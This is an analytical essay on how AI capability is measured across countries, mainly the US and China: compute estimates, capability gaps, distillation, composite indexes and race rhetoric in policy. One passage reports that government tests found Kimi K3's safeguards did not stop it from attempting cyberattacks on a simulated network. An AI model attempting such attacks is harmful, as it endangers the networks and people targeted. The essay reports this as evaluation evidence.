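Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works there. A model with authors in two countries therefore counts twice, as a joint paper does under full counting. Even with this double counting, the places on Stanford HAI's chart add up to only 89 models. At least six of the 95 must come from places the chart leaves out, so "none listed" for India doesn't mean zero.

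Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, and a high citation rate is one of their criteria. Any test of whether citations predict a country's count of notable models is therefore partly circular. The list also mixes very different models. The University of Illinois had three in 2025, as many as Meta or Moonshot. OpenAI had 19 and Anthropic seven, but that gap reflects how often each company releases a model more than whose best model is stronger.

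Judging countries by their best model avoids these problems but leaves only two serious competitors. Any indicator that ranks the United States first then gets the order right, and a random guess would do so half the time. A harder test is whether an indicator also predicts the size of the lead, but only compute has enough data to try this.

### How training compute improves a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, measuring its error and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each token takes about six calculations per active parameter:

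training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) applies this formula to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Multiplying 6 by 48 billion and by 35 trillion training tokens gives about 10²⁵ calculations. Training on the same text with every parameter active would have taken about 33 times as many.

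A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more text, and error falls fairly steadily as model size and the amount of text grow together. The developer can also have the trained model attempt many more problems and learn from the results, and can test more ideas before committing to one.

AI companies spend most of their research compute budgets on testing ideas. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of this spending at OpenAI and, among Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A country's total compute may therefore matter more through the experiments it allows than through the size of any single run.

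Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some of the models on its capability scale:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
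| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |

In the table, the largest American training run used about 30 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. But compute is a poor predictor of individual models' scores. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same, and GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

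Epoch AI calls its training compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and it has none for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1. American developers no longer report their training compute, so Stanford HAI warns that nobody can fully substantiate recent comparisons between the two countries. When Epoch AI can't work out a model's compute from its hardware or design, it sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores, so using those estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

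Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up these estimates by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the total. These country totals can't serve as an independent predictor either, because they cover only models already on Epoch AI's notable list.

### Why is China not further behind?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. In late 2025 its cloud companies were also spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. If each country's largest training runs are in proportion to its total compute, China's runs should match the American runs of this many months earlier:

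12 × ln(7) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 14.5

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate at fourfold to sixfold, which puts the lead between 13 and 17 months. There is little data on closed models since early 2025, so recent growth could be outside that range.

The measured gaps are much shorter. By the same formula, an eight-month gap would correspond to an American advantage of about three times, and a three-month gap to only one and a half times. The table shows how much the expected gap would change under different assumptions.

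| Assumption | American advantage in compute | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| National totals only | 7 times | 14.5 months |
| China's total includes chips it rents abroad | 5 times | 12 months |
| The leading laboratories differ more than the countries do | 10 times | 17 months |
| Distillation is worth three times as much compute to China | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| Both countries use the same improving methods | 7 times | 9 months |
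| The same, but methods reach China six months late | 7 times | 11 months |

The last two rows assume that better methods reduce the compute a laboratory needs for the same result to a third of the previous year's amount, which is an illustrative rate.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is sceptical that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. American laboratories can copy Chinese methods too, especially from open models, and if both sides gain equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. This is right about compute, but sharing methods still shortens the gap in months. A Chinese laboratory may have only as much compute as an American one had 14 months ago, but it can use today's methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold and spread immediately, the frontier advances fifteenfold a year in effective compute, and a sevenfold compute advantage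 gives a lead of only 12 × ln(7) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 8.6 months.

Methods spread quickly. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But followers need time to find out what works, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

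A developer that distils a stronger model, by training on its answers, can skip some of the work of discovering them. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved much smaller models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold. Only about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges.

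A threefold saving would be enough to account for the measured gaps, but distillation probably didn't save every Chinese laboratory that much. DeepSeek made very little use of American models, according to the American companies' own records. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, and Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a new training run. Moonshot could have used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stages of training, but most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability must have come from elsewhere.

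Chinese companies have had to train models more efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, at most half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Cunningham used LongCat's figure for the amount of training text because Moonshot hasn't published its own. DeepSeek has also invented methods that save memory and make training by trial and error more efficient.

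Epoch AI doubts that Chinese laboratories innovate faster overall, because Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, the scaling laws and reasoning models. American laboratories can also use sparse designs like Kimi K3's. Efficiency therefore better explains how Chinese companies build strong models with modest compute than why they would catch up with rivals who can use the same techniques.

If American companies spent a larger share of their compute on serving users than Chinese companies do, their advantage in research compute would be smaller than their total compute suggests. But evidence from China suggests that Chinese companies spend the larger share. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand already took up the vast majority of his side's compute.

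American compute is divided among several laboratories, but Chinese compute is probably even more dispersed. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes a Chinese supply divided among dozens of developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Comparing individual laboratories therefore makes the short gap between American and Chinese models harder to explain.

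Epoch AI's 10% figure probably includes some smuggled chips, and adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad shortens the expected gap by only two or three months. Leaving out imported chips would be a far bigger mistake. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware, so China's own chip output was a very poor predictor of its models.

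Public benchmarks can understate how far open models lag. Private tests have found them eight to ten months behind, about twice the gap on public tests. Benchmarks chosen by the developer can make a model look even better. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American lead in coding agents as large and not closing.

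Shared methods and benchmark bias could account for most of the difference between the expected and measured gaps. With shared methods, the expected gap is about nine months, which is within the range of the private tests. Distillation and rented chips could explain why some tests show a smaller gap. However, nobody has measured these effects separately, and a different rate of improvement in methods would change the nine-month estimate by a month or two.

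An older trend gives a rough test of whether compute predicts later performance. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. At those rates, China would have needed about two years to reach the level that other countries had already reached, and the gap in training compute would have nearly tripled after two more years. The performance gap has narrowed, rather than widening as the compute trend implied, from an average of seven months in 2023–2025 to about three by one measure in December 2026. Epoch AI's later data suggest that the compute gap did grow, though not dramatically, so both the compute trend and its link to performance were weaker than a simple forecast would assume.

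### What Chinese laboratory leaders say about compute

Chinese laboratory leaders mostly describe compute as their main limit. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones and were putting much of it into next-generation research, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Speakers estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai (Zhipu AI) said the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many of their strongest models private.

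According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, although DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but puts Nvidia's advantage in training at eight or ten to one.

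These leaders have reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses a lag and supports requests for more chips. But Lin's range makes the puzzle harder, because a hundredfold disadvantage alone would imply a gap of almost three years. Either he was comparing only the largest American companies with his own team, or extra compute improves models much less than the simple calculation assumes.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful at the same conference. He said the leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, as happened with electric cars, but only if China improved its chipmaking and its researchers took more risks.

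Cunningham argues that efficiency has made the compute lead matter less. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and Kimi K3 reached near-frontier performance with about a quarter of that. He estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for much of a year, could support a training programme of the same size. LongCat is partial evidence, since Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, but it performs well below the frontier.

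The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the American edge in AI rests on compute alone, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. But this argument depends on how well those other inputs are measured, and the measurements are poor. Epoch AI, for example, thinks the American laboratories probably have the best researchers, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices.

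Both views could be true if a country needs a lot of compute to compete but gains less from each further doubling. In that case, compute is a good indicator of whether a country can build near-frontier models, but a weaker indicator of how far apart two such countries are.

### Chips and money without a frontier laboratory

Some places have chips but no frontier laboratory. The United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025, which the Council on Foreign Relations equates to half of Huawei's output that year. The Emirates aren't on Stanford HAI's list of places with notable models, and Zeki counts only about 3,000 AI authors and inventors there. Taiwan isn't on the list either, although its company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip.

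France does have a laboratory that builds general-purpose models, Mistral. Epoch AI gave Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, an ECI score of 134.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 a month earlier, and frontier scores have been rising by about 14 points a year, so Mistral was at least ten months behind. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's interval for Mistral's score runs from 125 to 136.

Companies provide more examples than countries do, and they also show that owning more compute does not guarantee better models. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used, but its AI laboratory used only about half of them, and its models trailed OpenAI's. Amazon owns far more compute than its customer Anthropic, yet Amazon's best model is about six months behind the frontier. More chips help only if a company wants to build a frontier model and has people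 who know how.

Money is also a limited predictor of the models a country builds. Stanford HAI reports that more governments are pursuing "sovereign" AI of their own, while advanced model development remains concentrated in a few countries.

### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many indicators into a single score, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. The best known is Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Its 2024 edition used 42 indicators for 36 countries. Aigazine explains that the tool puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 and then takes weighted averages:

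scaled value = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Stanford set the default weights in consultation with a panel of experts, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), and users can change the weights. The United States has ranked first on the default weights since 2018.

The choice of weights can decide the order of the other countries. Zeki's researcher counts make a simple example with two indicators, the total number of AI authors and inventors and the number per 100,000 people. Scaling both across the countries Zeki covers, and then changing the weight on the total, gives these scores:

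| | All weight on the total | Half on each | 20% on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 79 | 66 |
| India | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| Germany | 21 | 36 | 45 |
| Singapore | 2 | 50 | 80 |

India ranks second under one weighting and last under the other two, while Singapore moves from last to first. Each weighting is valid for a different question, and the total matters more to a laboratory that needs to hire a thousand people.

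The scaling can also change the order. Leaving out the United States makes India's total the largest and raises its scaled value for that indicator from 22 to 100. With equal weights, Germany then scores 74 and Singapore 53, so they swap places although nothing about either country has changed.

Stanford's rankings seem to depend heavily on the choice of indicators. In the 2024 edition, which used data for 2023, Britain was third, India fourth and the Emirates fifth, according to TechRepublic's *Stanford Report*. The next edition put India third, with a score of 21.6, behind the United States at 78.6 and China at 37.0. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* describes this as a sharp jump from seventh place in 2023, although the earlier edition had placed India fourth for that year. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes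 changes to the set of indicators, which probably moved India down to seventh for 2023 and so made its later rise look larger.

The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media started and The Observer now publishes, gives a very different picture of India. Taiwan News reports that the index covers 93 countries with 108 indicators of talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commercial activity and government strategy. It ranks Singapore third, Britain fourth, South Korea fifth and Taiwan 16th, with India below Taiwan. Part of the reason is that the index, as SecurityInformed explains, combines totals with figures relative to population and the size of the economy, and small, rich countries do well on the relative figures.

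Both indexes rank the United States first and China second, but so does a single estimate of compute. Neither index ranks South Korea third, as the count of notable models does. The indexes' extra indicators mostly measure things other than model building, such as government strategy, investment or how widely people use AI. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) goes furthest in this direction, rating countries on AI in factories, ports, power systems and hospitals. It ranks China first with 96.0, South Korea second with 94.2 and Sweden third with 92.5. The United States, which has the strongest models in the world, is not in its top eight.

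## How have these measures shaped talk of an AI race?

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Politicians, executives and journalists have since backed their claims about the race with whichever indicator was prominent at the time, such as data in 2018 and model rankings in 2026. Many of these claims went well beyond what the indicators could support, with some overrating Chinese laboratories and others underrating them.

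### Data and the case against privacy rules

In April 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the US Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. He agreed that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but said American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* reports. Facebook had a direct interest, since it had reportedly delayed a device with face recognition because of privacy concerns.

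Zuckerberg had picked face recognition, the field where the data argument was strongest. Chinese companies came to lead NIST's tests of the technology, but part of their advantage came from police contracts and street camera data, which consent rules for Facebook's users did not affect.

He also implied that Chinese companies faced no comparable rules. Samm Sacks and Laskai replied that China was already building a data protection system to police its own technology companies. China passed a general privacy law in 2021, before the US Congress had passed one. Sacks told the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the supposed data advantage was "helping to bolster arguments against privacy regulation in the US".

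Some writers counted weak privacy as an advantage. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* cites a finding that Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumber the unwilling by five to one, and it lists public attitudes to privacy among the "green lights" for China's AI. The finding suggests at most that Chinese companies could collect more data, and it doesn't show whether they would build better models.

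Critics of the data argument had their own policy goals. According to CSET, Jason Matheny, then its director, was presenting a report that recommended more American spending on basic research when he said that data was not "a general-purpose resource".

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies".

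R1 supported the first of these claims, because it scored about as well on Epoch AI's scale as Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a month later. It did not support the second, because an American company could have trained a similar model without reporting it under Biden's order. The order required developers to report training runs above a certain amount of compute, and R1's training used about a twenty-fifth of that amount. The order had many other provisions, but R1's scores are not evidence that any of them slowed an American laboratory.

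Investors reacted more to a cost figure from DeepSeek, which had put the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. Many commentators took this as the whole cost of the model, although DeepSeek's paper had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January. If final runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax (12% and 23%), DeepSeek spent between $24 million and $46 million on research compute, before salaries. That is still cheap by American standards, but it is four to eight times the reported figure.

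### Years of underrating Chinese laboratories

A month before R1's release, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding discussed "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", an essay he had co-written, and said China was still "very much a fast follower" (EIG, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, 2024, a podcast transcript from an American think tank). This was accurate, because no Chinese model had led Epoch AI's index and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. But "illusion" suggests a much longer gap, as did some estimates. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes a time when China was "up to five years behind". Epoch AI's series, which begins in 2023, has never shown a gap of more than 14 months.

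The American government made a similar mistake in 2025, when it claimed dominance in AI based on tests of a single Chinese developer. After CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, tested several DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. DeepSeek was not the only strong Chinese developer. That November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored within five points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

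CAISI had also found DeepSeek behind on cost, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" was out of date on cost within a year.

### "Nearly erased" and eight months behind

In April 2026 Stanford HAI described the American lead over China in AI as nearly erased. *Fortune* repeated the phrase in its headline, "China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI" (Rogelberg, 2026). About two weeks later CAISI put China eight months behind.

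Stanford HAI relied on Arena scores, which are based on people's votes between two models' answers. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, so voters would have preferred the American one at least 85% of the time. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 56%, because Chinese models had become nearly as good at satisfying people who type everyday requests. CAISI measured how often models solve difficult tasks, including some their developers had never seen, and found that the gap was still large.

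The two results also concerned different models. Stanford HAI's top Chinese model was Dola-Seed 2.0, while CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI may not have evaluated China's most capable model.

Each publisher had a stake in the results. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, CAISI answers to a Secretary who had already declared American dominance, and a narrowing race makes better news for an annual report like Stanford's than a steady one. These interests affect which numbers get headlines, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

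Rogelberg's article also lists China's lead in patents, publications and industrial robots as part of the country's advance on the United States. This treats volume as leadership, and those totals do not support the claim that the model gap had closed.

China's share of AI papers fell between the last two editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index only because papers of unknown origin increased. A reader who saw China's share without the figure for papers of unknown origin could mistake the fall for a decline in Chinese AI research.

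### "China just erased America's AI lead"

Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which relied mainly on two Arena results. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the broader text ranking. Even by the article's own account, Kimi K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier weeks earlier, so a short American lead remained.

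Axios then compared these rankings with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap and suggested that the American lead "may have collapsed far faster than expected". Much of the apparent collapse came from switching from CAISI's tests to Arena's. Arena had already shown a small gap in March, before CAISI found a large one.

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published joint tests in which Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, reports that the Commerce Department maintained the United States still led. Despite its title, the piece opens by saying only that China is closing the gap.

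The department was right that the United States led, since general estimates also put Kimi K3 one and a half to five months behind. But the joint tests alone could not have shown this, because they covered only cyber skills, the two institutes called them preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which cyber tests the institutes ran.

People drew conflicting lessons from the same rankings. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who also invests in AI, called the result "concerning" and blamed bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) adds that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, questioned a trillion dollars of American spending. A ranking of websites built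 by AI models is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

Senator Tom Cotton acknowledged that the United States led in the best closed models but asked the Commerce Department to counter the spread of Chinese models (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote that China might be only three to six months behind. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate content. If he is right, the government was choosing which weaknesses of Chinese models to make public.

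American leaders had also treated an average gap as a forecast. According to Axios, they took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Those estimates described past releases, and Epoch AI's individual gaps had ranged from four to 14 months, so a short gap was always possible. Even a careful forecast by scaling01 looks too slow. In July it expected Chinese models to need until March 2027 to match Claude Mythos Preview, but in October Kimi K3.1 Pro drew level with a later Anthropic model on Artificial Analysis' scale, which differs from the one scaling01 used.

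### Did the claims change policy?

Claims about the race have accompanied many decisions. It is much harder to show that they caused any.

| Decision | What race claims were used to support | Outcome | Evidence that the claims mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law, 2018–2021 | lighter rules | Congress passed no general law | weak, since earlier attempts had also failed |
| Pentagon AI budget, 2021–2024 | more money | the request rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion | timing only |
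| Chip export controls, 2022 | tighter controls | the Biden administration imposed them | fairly good |
| California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, 2024 | no bill | the governor vetoed it | weak, since he gave other reasons |
| Biden's AI order, 2025 | repeal | Trump revoked it | none for R1, which came out the same day |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | the ban | the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 | the claims failed |

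The evidence that talk of a race shaped policy is strongest for export controls, because Transformer names the people involved. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Matheny served on that commission and then worked at the White House, as did two other advocates of the controls. They acted on measures of compute, which track model strength better than papers or data do. But officials also justified the controls on military grounds, and might have imposed them even if they had not believed in a race.

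The belief that the US is in an AI race with China was used to justify withholding chips, and later to support nearly the opposite policy of selling them. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology, and David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to build its own. If a race can justify both policies, it isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

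Comparisons of AI spending are less clear. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. His figure almost certainly excluded private money, since Stanford HAI found that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. Officials don't always believe such claims. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks). One of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

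Opponents of AI regulation have often invoked a race with China, with mixed results. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", and the AI Now Institute describes the same argument in fights over privacy and antitrust law. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed SB 1047, but the veto message objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. Lawfare notes that advertisements for the ban on state AI laws also invoked China, and the Senate still rejected the ban almost unanimously.

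Transformer also has an interest here. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy.

### The harm of calling it a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both a real race and talk of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argues that the idea of an arms race creates risks of its own.

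Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, notably in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). According to a critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many promoters of the story gain from it through investments and looser rules, and the race to AGI is really among American companies. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point out that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that they see no sign of a state crash programme to build it.

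The fear is that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though China is racing, China may decide that it has to. The evidence for this is thin so far. The most direct example in Transformer's account comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

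Critics of the race rhetoric concede that competition is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry inevitable for now. The critics' case also concerns China's intentions, which are separate from what its laboratories can build. As evidence, Transformer notes that Zhipu, now Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the frontier. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* lists exaggeration of China's AI capabilities among the critics' complaints, but that complaint became hard to sustain for language models in 2026.

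Underestimating a rival can also do harm. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. A company that planned its defences around CAISI's eight-month gap would have prepared too slowly, because GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in hacking. This is a reason to build defences faster, but it doesn't show that American laboratories need lighter rules, and American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model.

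Lawfare objects to the race metaphor because AI development has no finish line and AI knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. The past three years fit the second point well. A lead that others can copy within months is worth having, but it is a poor reason to expect permanent dominance.

### The missile gap

The best-known American precedent is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The analysts had no way to count the missiles, so they projected what Soviet industry could produce. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

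By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and the Soviet Union probably had about four. The United States was well ahead. Correcting the estimate did not reverse the policy based on it. Kennedy's administration still expanded its missile force, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Forecasts of Chinese AI based on papers, population or data resemble the 1957 estimate because they predict an outcome from the means of producing it. The comparison no longer holds once models are public. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3, so a mistaken claim about it can be refuted within a week, as Axios's headline was. Unreleased models on both sides are still hidden.

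### Ding's case for counting adoption

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that analysts judge national power too much by the ability to create new technology and too little by the ability to spread it through an economy. His examples include the Soviet Union, which looked formidable by counts of innovation because it had a huge research workforce and achieved famous firsts in space, but whose factories and offices were slow to adopt new methods. He thinks counts of papers, patents and research spending now overstate China's power in the same way.

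*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's book, which examines how technology spread through economies in three industrial revolutions. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across far more industries and pulled ahead. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster through the American economy. A statistical chapter extends the analysis to a wider set of countries. On AI, Ding finds that China trails the United States in software engineering skills and in how many businesses adopt new technology.

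Ding writes about economic power, so he does not explain why paper counts fail to predict which country has the best model. His argument applies equally to direct tests of models, because a country could hold the top score on every benchmark and gain little economically if its firms did not use the models.

One reviewer, Daniel Drezner, argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will spread everywhere. Ding replies that researchers can estimate this early, for instance by counting how many patent classes use a technology's vocabulary. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, object that Ding infers good institutions from good outcomes, and he accepts that he does not specify which training systems work.

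David Kang thinks size explains Japan's failure better. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, while China has four times as many and could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, below Japan's peak of 71%. This weakens Kang's point but doesn't refute it, because a country that is poorer per person can still have more room to grow.

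The newest difficulty is that China may no longer be slow to adopt. Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* interviews Ding on that question. DW reports that Chinese models are now widely used in the country's businesses, government services and consumer devices, and the state's AI+ Initiative aims to spread them further. China installed more than 295,000 industrial robots against 34,200 in the United States, according to figures Rogelberg cites. If AI follows the same pattern, Ding's theory would be a reason to rate China higher. But robots are concentrated in factories, so robot counts are weak evidence of how many offices, hospitals and small firms use AI.
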